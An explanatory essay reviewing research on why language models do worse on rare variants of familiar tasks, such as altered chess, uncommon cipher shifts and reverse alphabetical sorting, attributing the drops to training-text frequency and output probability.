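# How Far Training-Text Frequency Explains Why Language Models Do Worse on Variants of Familiar Tasks and Games

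## Familiar tasks, variant tasks and what a drop in accuracy could mean

Large language models often do well on the usual form of a task and worse on a variant that looks no harder. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) showed models the first few moves of a chess game and asked whether all of them were legal, both in standard chess and in a variant where the knights and bishops swap starting squares. The pieces move as usual in the variant, and the question can still be answered by setting up the board and checking each move in turn. OpenAI's GPT-4, which did best in their tests, was still less accurate on the variant.

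In one opening from their prompts, White moves the king's pawn two squares, Black moves the king's pawn one, White brings a bishop to e2 and Black brings a bishop to c5. These moves are all legal in ordinary chess. In the variant, White's bishops start on b1 and g1, behind their own pawns, and neither can get to e2. Anyone who answers "legal" out of habit makes a default-rule error, an answer that is right under the usual rules but wrong under the stated ones. To catch this error, the researchers made half of the openings legal only in ordinary chess and the other half legal only in the variant. They also asked the models where the knights and bishops start in the variant. This simpler question is a comprehension check, which tests whether a model has understood the changed condition at all.

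The explanation for a drop in accuracy on such a test depends on how a language model acquires its skill at chess.

### How a language model learns and answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

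Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, repeats this prediction task over a huge body of text, the training corpus. When the model gives the actual next token too little probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the same token would get a little more next time. The model learns chess from game records, opening manuals and forum arguments, not from rules written into the program, because some grasp of the game makes the next token in such text easier to predict. Researchers disagree about how deep that grasp goes.

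Training corpora are very large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on about six trillion tokens of text, all of which is public. The companies behind the best-known models don't publish their corpora, so a researcher who wants to know how often base-9 arithmetic or a chess variant appears in GPT-4's training text has to estimate it from other text.

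To use a trained model, a person writes a prompt and the model continues it, with no change to its weights. Wu and colleagues mostly described the task in the prompt and gave no worked examples. The model therefore gets a changed rule as a sentence or two in the prompt, while for the ordinary rule it can draw on everything its weights retain from pretraining.

Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so a long calculation turns into a series of short ones. In 2023, people usually got a chain of thought by asking for it. Wu and colleagues ran their tests with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step", and the models generally did worse on the variants either way.

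Developers now also train models to reason step by step, and a model with this further training is called a reasoning model. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 Think models learn from examples of step-by-step reasoning, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A program can check many of these rewards, for example by testing whether a final mathematical answer is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of developing Olmo 3, divides reinforcement learning between a generator, which writes the attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model on them. A reward for a correct final answer does not depend on how common the answer is in text, which gives some reason to expect that the training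 weakens any effect of frequency. However, the developers choose which tasks the model practises, and a chess variant may not be among them.

Researchers have not settled how much each phase of training contributes to a model's behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) analysed only next-word prediction because they conjectured that the longest phase does most to shape the system. That phase was still the longest for Olmo 3. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 of the roughly 56 days that its developers needed to produce the larger reasoning model. But time is only a rough guide to influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. It also finds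 that current systems still do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, as one would expect if the pretraining corpus still had some influence on their behaviour.

### Default tasks and counterfactual variants

A default task is a task under the conditions that hold in most examples of it in text, such as arithmetic in base 10. A counterfactual variant is the same task with one stated condition or rule changed. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function, f_w(x) = y, where f maps an input x to an output y under a set of conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base.

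The sum 46 + 27 is 73 in base 10 and 74 in base 9. In base 9, six plus seven is thirteen, or one nine and four, so the last digit is 4 and 1 is carried; then four, two and one make seven. The procedure is the same except that it carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well in either base, while one that has learned something narrower, perhaps a set of memorized base-10 sums, should do worse in base 9, where 73 would be a natural mistake.

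This inference holds only if the two versions are about equally hard. Wu and colleagues state that condition when they describe the method, and later admit that they could not always meet it.

"Counterfactual" is a rather strong word for these variants, because the researchers claimed only that they were less common in the corpus than the default. Base 9, which one of the eleven tasks uses, is an old idea. Another task asks models to run programs in an invented language that numbers the items of a list from 1, as MATLAB and R do. If some of the variants were fairly common in the corpus, the tests would understate how much unfamiliarity lowers accuracy.

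### Three ways to change a game

Games suit this kind of work because a program can check the moves. But experimenters change games in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse with one another.

One kind of experiment changes a rule. Wu and colleagues did this with chess and with SET, a card game in which players look for three cards that are either all alike or all different on each of four attributes: colour, shape, shading and number. Their SET variant reverses the requirement for number alone, so that exactly two of the three cards must have the same number. After such a change, some correct answers in the ordinary game become wrong. The chess swap is a borderline case because the pieces move as usual and only their starting arrangement differs. But the starting arrangement is one of the rules of chess, and the prompt announces the change.

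In another kind of variant, the rules stay the same but the position is unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the strongest move in positions of three degrees of familiarity. The familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For an intermediate group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position found in the database. For the unfamiliar group, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, subject to a few checks, such as no pawns on impossible squares. The rules for legal moves are the same in all three groups, so a player who knows how the pieces move can list the legal moves even in a random position, though choosing the best one may be hard.

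A disguised game keeps the rules and positions and changes only the description. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, turned tic-tac-toe into a game about numbers. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a square with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15 and no other three numbers do. Claiming a number is the same as marking its cell, so each position and move in one game corresponds to exactly one in the other. Another of their disguises is a story about players trying to cross a river 15 units wide in three jumps.

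How useful a memorised answer is depends on how the experiment changes the task. If a rule changes, the answer may well be wrong. If the position is unfamiliar, the model has no exact answer to recall, only similar positions that appear in print. If the game is disguised, the memorised answer is still right, provided the model recognises the game and translates the answer into the new terms. Rada and Lisý found that models frequently named the original game in their reasoning. A model that copes with disguises could still fail on a changed rule, so evidence about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

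### Three explanations of a drop

If accuracy does fall in one of these settings, the reason may be that the variant is rarer in training text. On this frequency account, accuracy depends on how common the task was in training text and how probable its inputs and outputs are as text. McCoy and colleagues define task probability as the chance that a randomly selected sample of text illustrates the task. Training includes more examples of a more probable task, and neural networks generally do better with more examples. Ordinary chess openings are common in books and databases, while openings with the knights and bishops exchanged appear far less often, although the arrangement does exist in Chess960, a variant that people play. McCoy and colleagues predict that a model will do worse on a rare task than on a common one of equal complexity, but they explicitly do not claim that it can't do the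 rare one.

Wu and colleagues address the objection that a drop in accuracy is trivial because any learner does better at what it has practised. They argue that a good enough learner would extract the concept of addition from common cases and apply it to uncommon ones, much as physicists use mathematics to work out what would happen in a universe unlike ours. If they are right, the existence of a drop is unsurprising, but its size indicates how general the learned procedure is.

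A drop in accuracy could also mean that the variant is harder. Making a variant exactly as difficult as the original task is hard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-11 addition involves one more digit symbol than base 10, and that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Pleiss and colleagues also acknowledge that their scattered chess positions differ from the familiar ones in material and tactical character as well as in novelty, so either kind of difference could lead to worse moves. People might well do worse on such variants too, at least under time pressure. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would succeed with enough time to think and revise.

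The remaining explanation is that the model was never pursuing the aim of the game. McCoy and colleagues urge readers to think of a model at work on mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". They do not apply this to winning and losing, but the idea extends naturally to them. A system that continues game records in the manner of strong players will produce good moves in familiar positions, whether or not anything in it is directed at winning. In an altered game, the likely continuation may not be the winning move. A drop in accuracy would then point to weak goal-directedness as well as weak chess. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its capabilities to bring about a given outcome. The legality test described at the start has little bearing on this explanation, since a yes-or-no question about the rules involves no attempt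 to win.

The three explanations can all be true of the same drop, and they are sometimes hard to distinguish. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model must give a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A model might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. The variant is then harder because it takes two steps, but the extra step is needed only because the model relies on the familiar key, which is what the frequency account would predict. Similarly, a system could be directed at winning and still choose bad moves because the position is rare. To find out how much of a drop each explanation accounts for, researchers need tests that vary frequency while keeping difficulty as nearly fixed as possible.

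## How often a task appears in training text

McCoy and colleagues built tests of this kind by working out what problem a language model's training solves, then asking where a good solution to that problem would be weak. They borrow this approach from biology and cognitive science and call it teleological, after the Greek *telos*, meaning goal or end. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and finds them again months later. As its feeding habits would suggest, it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food.

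The same reasoning can predict weaknesses. People walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs, and some biologists blame the mismatch for back pain. Decoding a cipher or applying a formula is likewise a new use for a system trained to predict the next word, and McCoy and colleagues expected its accuracy on such tasks to depend on the statistics of its training text. They treat the approach mainly as a source of hypotheses and don't think it can explain everything about these systems.

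The researchers predicted that rare tasks are harder for a model than common ones, but not impossible. To test this, they only had to treat the common and the rare task alike, so they mostly just asked for the answer. If they had claimed that rare tasks were impossible, they would have had to try every prompting method they could think of.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, *How* becomes *Ipx*. The same procedure, moving each letter back by the stated number, decodes all 25 possible shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common in text than the rest. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

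McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sentences from a news site, encoded in each of the 25 shift ciphers. The prompt always stated the shift and included a sample sentence with its coded form. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and 51% at shift 13, but less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at shift 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% correctly at shift 13 and none at any other shift.

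Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. If longer shifts were harder because they require more counting, accuracy would decline steadily from shift 1 to shift 25, and shift 2 would fall between its neighbours. With shift 13, the same operation encodes and decodes because 13 is half of 26, so a model can't go wrong by moving letters in the wrong direction. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4 succeeded at shifts 1 and 3 and failed at 2.

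GPT-4's wrong answers on the rare shifts were often fluent. One message should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Such errors suggest that the probability of the answer as text also matters, apart from the rarity of the task.

Better prompts improve accuracy on rare shifts, which is consistent with the modest form of the claim. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar et al., 2024), GPT-4's accuracy was zero at most cipher shifts when the prompt asked for the answer directly, and averaged 32% when the prompt led the model through a chain of thought. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generates a written strategy for the task and adds it to the prompt. This brought larger gains on the less common shifts, possibly because the strategy covers what to do when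 a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. So the models of that period could do at least part of the work at rare shifts, but they needed much more guidance there than at common ones.

McCoy and colleagues also tested Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds *-ay*, so that *there* becomes *erethay*. They compared it with a variant they invented called Boar Etruscan, which is no harder to compute but adds *-uv* instead, so that *there* becomes *erethuv*. GPT-4 correctly translated 39% of English sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan.

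The invented ending also makes the answer less probable as text, so this comparison could mix two effects. To separate them, the researchers estimated the probability of each sentence with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and included the estimate in their statistical analysis. The difference between the two codes remained significant. It is hard to say how closely GPT-2's estimates match the probabilities GPT-4 would assign to Boar Etruscan text.

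Pig Latin also allows a finer comparison, because speakers differ in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. *In* can become *inway*, *inay*, *inyay* or *inhay*, while words that begin with a consonant take the same form in all four versions. GPT-4's accuracy at producing these versions rose with their frequency in text, from 23% to 42%. Its accuracy at turning Pig Latin back into English did not differ significantly between versions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier for a model than writing one.

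In the acronym task, the model had to join the first letters of seven words or, in the rare version, their second letters. Both versions had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 76% on first letters and 3% on second letters. These versions seem less well matched than the two codes, since finding a second letter may take an extra step. The researchers checked that the models could spell, and GPT-4 correctly spelled out 999 of 1,000 words. But writing out a whole word letter by letter is easier than picking its second letter without writing anything down.

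Researchers tested GPT-4's arithmetic on (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the first formula and 0% on the second. Because the formulas give different answers for the same input (622.4 and 490.2 for 328), the researchers also tested different inputs chosen to give matching answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% and 0%. It may have remembered some of the correct conversions instead of calculating them, since text for international readers often gives temperatures in both units.

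The sorting experiment has the best control. The models sorted words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and numbers into ascending or descending order. The table shows their accuracy and how many times the phrase for each order appears in C4, a large public collection of web pages.

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
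| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

(An appendix gives 95,492 for the first count, which leaves the ratio at about 150 to 1.) Accuracy differed greatly between the two orders when one was far more common, but hardly at all when they were about equally common. The results for sorting numbers show that sorting backwards isn't generally hard for these models. Sorting words backwards could still be harder than sorting them forwards, because people recite and print the alphabet in one direction but count in both. Any such extra difficulty would itself come from the rarity of the backward alphabet in text.

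These models are long out of date, and the same researchers later used OpenAI's o1 to examine whether training for reasoning removes the effect. The 2023 experiments established a pattern across several unrelated tasks, even though there was no particular reason for shift 2 to be harder for the models than shift 3.

### Counting tasks in a corpus

GPT-4's training text is unpublished, so McCoy and colleagues used C4 as a stand-in. For Pig Latin, they also checked the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources.

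Tasks are hard to count even in a public corpus, because documents that contain an example of a shift cipher rarely say so. The researchers first searched for coded text itself, by looking for common words in their shifted forms, but too many of the matches meant something else. For example, moving each letter of *stop* back by one gives *rsno*, which matches the initials of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They then searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" (short for "rotate by 13") and "the next letter in the alphabet", read the results and removed false matches, such as a gene called ROT2. They counted each document once.

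A count like this is a good estimate of task probability only if the stand-in corpus resembles the real training data and the search phrases find a fair sample of the relevant documents. The number of mentions must also be proportional to the number of worked examples, since a model learns little about decoding a cipher from a passing reference to it. Counts for sorting also miss many examples, because people often alphabetize lists without saying so.

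Some of the counts are also small: the Pig Latin search found only 75 usable documents in C4 and 148 in the Pile. In both corpora, *-way* is the most common ending for words that begin with a vowel, but when Vaux and Nevins surveyed speakers in 2003, many more people preferred *-ay*. McCoy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between speech surveys and online text, or to the passage of time. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, the ranking depends on the source of the data.

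The cipher results include a more serious exception to the frequency explanation. Shift 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 decoded it less accurately than shifts 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues leave this unexplained, though they suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4. The mix could matter because shift 13 appears mostly on forums, while shifts 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers.

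The difference between mentioning a cipher and showing how it decodes might also explain this. An explanation of a cipher usually prints the plain message next to the coded one, while a forum user who hides a spoiler posts only the coded text. If so, forum posts would raise the count for shift 13 but give a model little to learn from. GPT-3.5's results fit this explanation poorly, because shift 13 was the only shift it could decode.

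*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides a little further evidence that shift 3 is prominent in training text. Of six models asked whether they knew the Caesar cipher, four used a shift of 3 as the example in their replies. However, Caesar himself used a shift of 3, so a well-informed person would probably choose the same example.

Later studies have faced the same problem with stand-ins. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (Yuan He and colleagues, 2025) counted names in Dolma, the public corpus behind earlier OLMo models. It also tested those counts on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, without knowing how much those models' training text overlaps with Dolma. A rough stand-in is good enough when frequencies differ by a factor of 150, but it is of little use for ranking tasks that are all fairly common. This limitation alone may explain the shift 13 result.

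### From correlation to cause

Researchers can avoid stand-ins by testing models whose training text is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), before the cipher experiments. They tested three models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, the largest of them GPT-J with six billion parameters. They asked the models to add numbers, multiply them and convert between units of time, and counted how often each number appears in the Pile.

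Their measure is a performance gap, the average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the terms minus the average accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%)

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between frequent and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Multiplying by 24 takes the same skill as multiplying by 23, but accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Even the "rare" numbers in these tests appear millions of times in the corpus.

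The exception was converting decades to years, which GPT-J did almost perfectly after eight worked examples, with no gap between frequent and rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues note that this task only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned the rule in full. They also say they may have counted the wrong thing. If the model did learn the rule, the effect of frequency can disappear once a model has a procedure that works for every input.

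Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Something else could make a number both common and easy. Small and round numbers, for example, appear often in text and are easier to multiply. The same problem applies to whole tasks, because people write more about procedures that are simple and useful. McCoy and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing pairs of tasks that differ very little, such as shifts 2 and 3, but they could not test the effect of changing the training text.

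Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how close a model comes to storing a relation, such as that between a country and its currency, in a simple linear form. This measure rose with the number of times the two terms appear together in the training text (r = 0.82), and was less closely related to the frequency of either term alone. The finding helps identify which frequency to count, but even a strong correlation doesn't establish that frequency is the cause.

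To test causation, researchers have to train models on altered text, and at present they can do this only with small models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but France appears about three times as often in the paper's corpus, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often will get this question wrong.

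At many points in training, researchers checked which of three things best predicted the models' answers: how often each country had appeared so far, which country the question named first, or the countries' true areas. Frequency was the best predictor for the first few hundred steps. After that, the models tended to choose a country by its position in the question, and only later, if at all, by its area.

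The researchers then changed the training text in two ways. In one set of runs, they varied the share of sentences that correctly compare two countries, keeping the total amount of text fixed. At 0% and 0.01%, the models never learned to compare and kept answering by position. At 0.1% they learned the comparison after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. The frequency of the task determined whether the models learned it. The task's simplicity can't explain the difference, because the researchers set the frequency themselves.

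Ordinary text mentions a few countries constantly and most of them rarely. The other set of runs used passages chosen so that each country appeared about equally often. In these runs, the early tendency to choose the familiar name was much weaker, and the models learned the true comparison sooner. With ordinary text, the tendency faded but never disappeared, and even late in training the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

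A model could have memorized some comparisons, because the added sentences had exactly the same form as the test questions and covered all the countries. The researchers also had to change which passages the model read to even out the countries, and this changed the subject matter. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results in ways they didn't control.

Chan and colleagues also looked for the same phases in OLMo 2, whose training text and intermediate versions are public. In the earliest available version of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These include eight of the nine that ask for the *smaller* item, where picking the familiar name is usually wrong. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the two larger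 ones did. The researchers did not alter the training text for these models, so they do not claim to have shown causation at that scale. Still, the similarity to the small experiments makes it more likely that those experiments are a fair guide to larger models.

A related experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) bears more directly on changed rules. Researchers trained small models on data in which a copying rule usually applies but a rarer rule sometimes overrides it. This mixture was enough to push accuracy below chance for part of training. Guessing would have produced accuracy near chance, so the models were applying the common rule where the rare one held, much as a person does in a default-rule error. It is unclear how far this result applies to models trained on natural text.

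Together, these experiments strongly suggest that a task's frequency in training text affects accuracy and isn't only a sign that the task is easy. They don't show that frequency explains all of any particular drop in GPT-4's accuracy, because no one has retrained GPT-4 on text with more examples of shift 2.

### Exact matches and related documents

Even if frequency does matter, it is unclear what researchers should count. If a model answers by recalling a text that contains the answer, only close matches to the question help. If it has learned a procedure from many examples, documents about other cases of the same procedure also help, and the model might be able to solve a variant that never appears in the corpus.

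Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared several kinds of task on this point. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. For each task they collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, such as a Spanish phrase and its English translation. From the corpus they estimated how likely the answer phrase is given the question phrase:

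P(answer phrase | question phrase) = (documents with both) / (occurrences of the question phrase)

They then checked how closely the model's probabilities followed these estimates. They call a close match memorization, even if the model copies no passage word for word. The match was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and not significant for translation. Larger models followed the corpus more closely on trivia, but less closely on translation and reasoning.

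In large enough models, accuracy nevertheless rose with the number of relevant phrase pairs on all the tasks. Wang and colleagues note that either memorization or better generalization could produce this pattern, since more relevant text helps with both. Their evidence on mathematics is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the word problems. The researchers instead measured how closely the models' written reasoning resembled a correct solution.

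The most detailed evidence on mathematical reasoning comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and five million documents from the models' training text. For each document, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would have changed the probability of the model's answer. Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model for every document, so they used an approximation called an influence function.

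They did this for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of the mathematical answers did appear elsewhere in the five million documents, but in documents that had little influence.

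Text that shows how to do the calculation did influence the mathematical answers. For the slope questions, influential documents included code that subtracts one pair of coordinates from another and divides, and textbook exercises that state the formula. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap.

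The five million documents are a small sample of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues admit that it may have missed rare documents with the exact answers. If so, the models could be relying on recall. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they found that questions that only looked like the mathematical ones did not produce the same overlap. They also chose types of question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the study explains more about how these models succeed than about why models fail. The overlap appeared only between questions of the same type.

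The cipher results seem to conflict with this, because if a model learns procedures from related documents, GPT-4's practice at shifts 1 and 3 should have helped it at shift 2. It may not have helped partly because GPT-4 had to produce the decoded sentence straight away, whereas Ruis and colleagues had their models write out the steps. When Prabhakar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for steps, its accuracy on rare shifts rose a good deal. A procedure such as "move each letter back by *n*" is easy to learn from examples at other shifts, but without written steps the model needs something like a ready-made table for each shift, which training text would supply only for the common ones. Much the same could be true of arithmetic in base 9.

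Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much exposure to a new setting a model needs before it can carry a procedure over to it. They used models with 100 million parameters and generated arithmetic word problems in which the same calculation can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, problems in one setting had up to 20 operations. Problems in a second setting had only two, and the researchers varied how many of these problems there were. They then trained all the models by reinforcement learning on long and short problems in both settings.

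When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or was missing altogether, the later training did not enable the model to apply the skill there. When very simple examples in that setting made up 1% of the text, the later training succeeded, even for problems with 20 operations, which had appeared in pretraining only in the first setting. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right in every step, so this measures what the model can do at best.

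The percentages don't transfer to large models. In a corpus of six trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, 1% would be sixty billion tokens, and few tasks can take up that much text. The larger OLMo 2 models learned to compare countries from ordinary text, where Chan and colleagues describe the relevant evidence as sparse. Merullo and colleagues found that models with six or seven billion parameters needed far less exposure than one with a billion, though they tested only three models. The share of text that a task needs therefore probably falls as models grow, so a variant too rare for one model may be common enough for a larger one trained on the same corpus.

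## How likely the correct answer is as text

Even on a common task, some correct answers are less probable as text than others. GPT-4 correctly decoded about half of the shift-13 messages it was given, which were ordinary sentences from the news. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would do worse on improbable sentences, even though each coded message has only one correct decoding.

### Why the answer's probability should matter

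Suppose that a language model's job is to choose the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The input is the same for every candidate output, so P(input) makes no difference to the choice. The most probable output is therefore the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate output fits the input. The prior, P(output), also called the output probability, measures how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the input.

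With a cipher, only one plain message produces a given coded message, so every other candidate has a likelihood of zero and should be ruled out, however high its prior. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If a model's estimate of the likelihood is slightly off, several candidates remain possible, and the prior helps decide between them.

One of the researchers' test sentences ends with "a bridge of their owl". In the code, this differs by a single letter from the much more natural "a bridge of their own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's likelihood is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that the sentence with "own" is 200 times as probable as text. If the prior of the "owl" sentence counts as 1, the scores are:

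- "owl": 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- "own": 0.01 × 200 = 2.0

The wrong answer is more probable, even though the likelihood favours the right one by 90 to 1, because the prior favours the wrong one by 200 to 1. If the model decodes more exactly, with likelihoods of 0.99 for the right answer and 0.001 for the wrong one, the right answer becomes more probable by about 5 to 1. The right answer is more probable whenever the likelihood favours it by a larger factor than the prior favours the wrong one, so more exact computation weakens the effect of output probability.

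McCoy and colleagues' derivation describes the problem that a language model has to solve. They expect a system that solves it approximately to behave in this way, whether or not it works out a likelihood and a prior and multiplies them.

### Tests with probable and improbable sentences

To test the prediction, the researchers made three sets of sentences. The probable set came from the news site. For the middle set, they used RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, to replace some words with others that were grammatical but unlikely in context. Each new word had as many letters or tokens as the one it replaced. For the improbable set, they shuffled all the words of each middle sentence except the first and last. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the middle set and "Are their jungle of dogs a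 yet climbing own?" in the improbable set.

Without the control on length, the improbable sentences might have been longer, giving the model more chances to make mistakes. For the cipher, the researchers also used GPT-2 to check that the sets differed in the probability of the answer but hardly in the probability of the question. The questions were similarly probable because almost any sentence looks like random letters when encoded.

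The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Joining first letters into a word | 76% | 67% |

The word-reversal result is perhaps the most surprising, because reversing a list of words doesn't require knowing what they mean. GPT-4 did it almost perfectly when the result was a normal sentence, but failed nearly half the time when the result was a shuffled one. Someone who tested it only on normal sentences would have concluded that it had learned the procedure, and shuffled sentences hardly ever turn up in ordinary test material.

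The answers in the acronym task were single words, some common and some rare. Accuracy was 9 points lower on rare words for GPT-4 and 21 points lower for the weaker GPT-3.5, which fell from 39% to 18%. The derivation would suggest a smaller gap in the more accurate model, though two models aren't much evidence.

Output probability also affected counting. When the researchers asked for the number of items in a list, accuracy depended more closely on how common the correct number is in text than on its size. Because large numbers tend to be rarer, the researchers also compared accuracy on common numbers with accuracy on neighbours one or two away that were at most half as common. The neighbours were evenly spread on both sides, so the average size was the same. Both models did much better on the common numbers. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30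 for a list of 29.

The probability of the input had a weaker effect than the probability of the answer. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the shift-13 code, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. Input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and it had small, opposite effects on counting letters and counting words.

McCoy and colleagues had expected this difference. The prior affects the answer whenever a model has any uncertainty about it, which is nearly always. The probability of the question should matter mainly when the answer depends on a fact that the model could have learned only from text about that particular input. A birthday is such a fact, since it can't be worked out from a person's name. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages, and for 23%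 of those mentioned least. The gap that Razeghi and colleagues found between common and rare numbers suggests that GPT-J also relied on text about the particular numbers for some multiplications.

Encoding and decoding are the same operation in the shift-13 cipher, so the inherent difficulty of the task can't explain a gap between them. On the probable sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding, where the English is the answer, and 21% when encoding, where the English is the question. If anything, decoding should be harder, since the usual instructions for it involve counting backwards through the alphabet.

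In one task, McCoy and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the answer's probability from that of the question's. They asked the models to swap every *a*, *an* and *the* with the word before it, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83% on the most probable sentences to 2% on the least probable. But the question and the answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so an improbable answer nearly always goes with an improbable question, and a regression can't reliably estimate the effect of one with the other held fixed. Further experiments led the researchers to think that the answer's probability was the main cause. Even so, this drop is weaker evidence for the effect of the answer's probability than the smaller drop in the cipher task, where the questions were about equally probable.

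### Wrong answers that are likelier than the right one

If the prior causes a model's errors, its wrong answers should be more probable as text than the right ones. The "owl" sentence comes from a test of this. The researchers changed one word in each probable sentence to a similar word that made less sense, then encoded the result. Both models produced the more natural sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 changed "otters" to "others" in a sentence about needing to collaborate with them, and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility".

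When a model decodes less exactly, the prior should influence its answer more, and GPT-4's errors at rarer shifts fit this well. At shift 13, its answers were on average about three single-letter edits away from the correct sentence. At shift 10, they were about 68 edits away and often unrelated to the message. For one sentence about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

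Not all of the errors fit this pattern. In one message, the model wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", which is a much more common word. The prompt had mentioned ciphers, which apparently made related words like "decryption" more likely in that context than they are in general.

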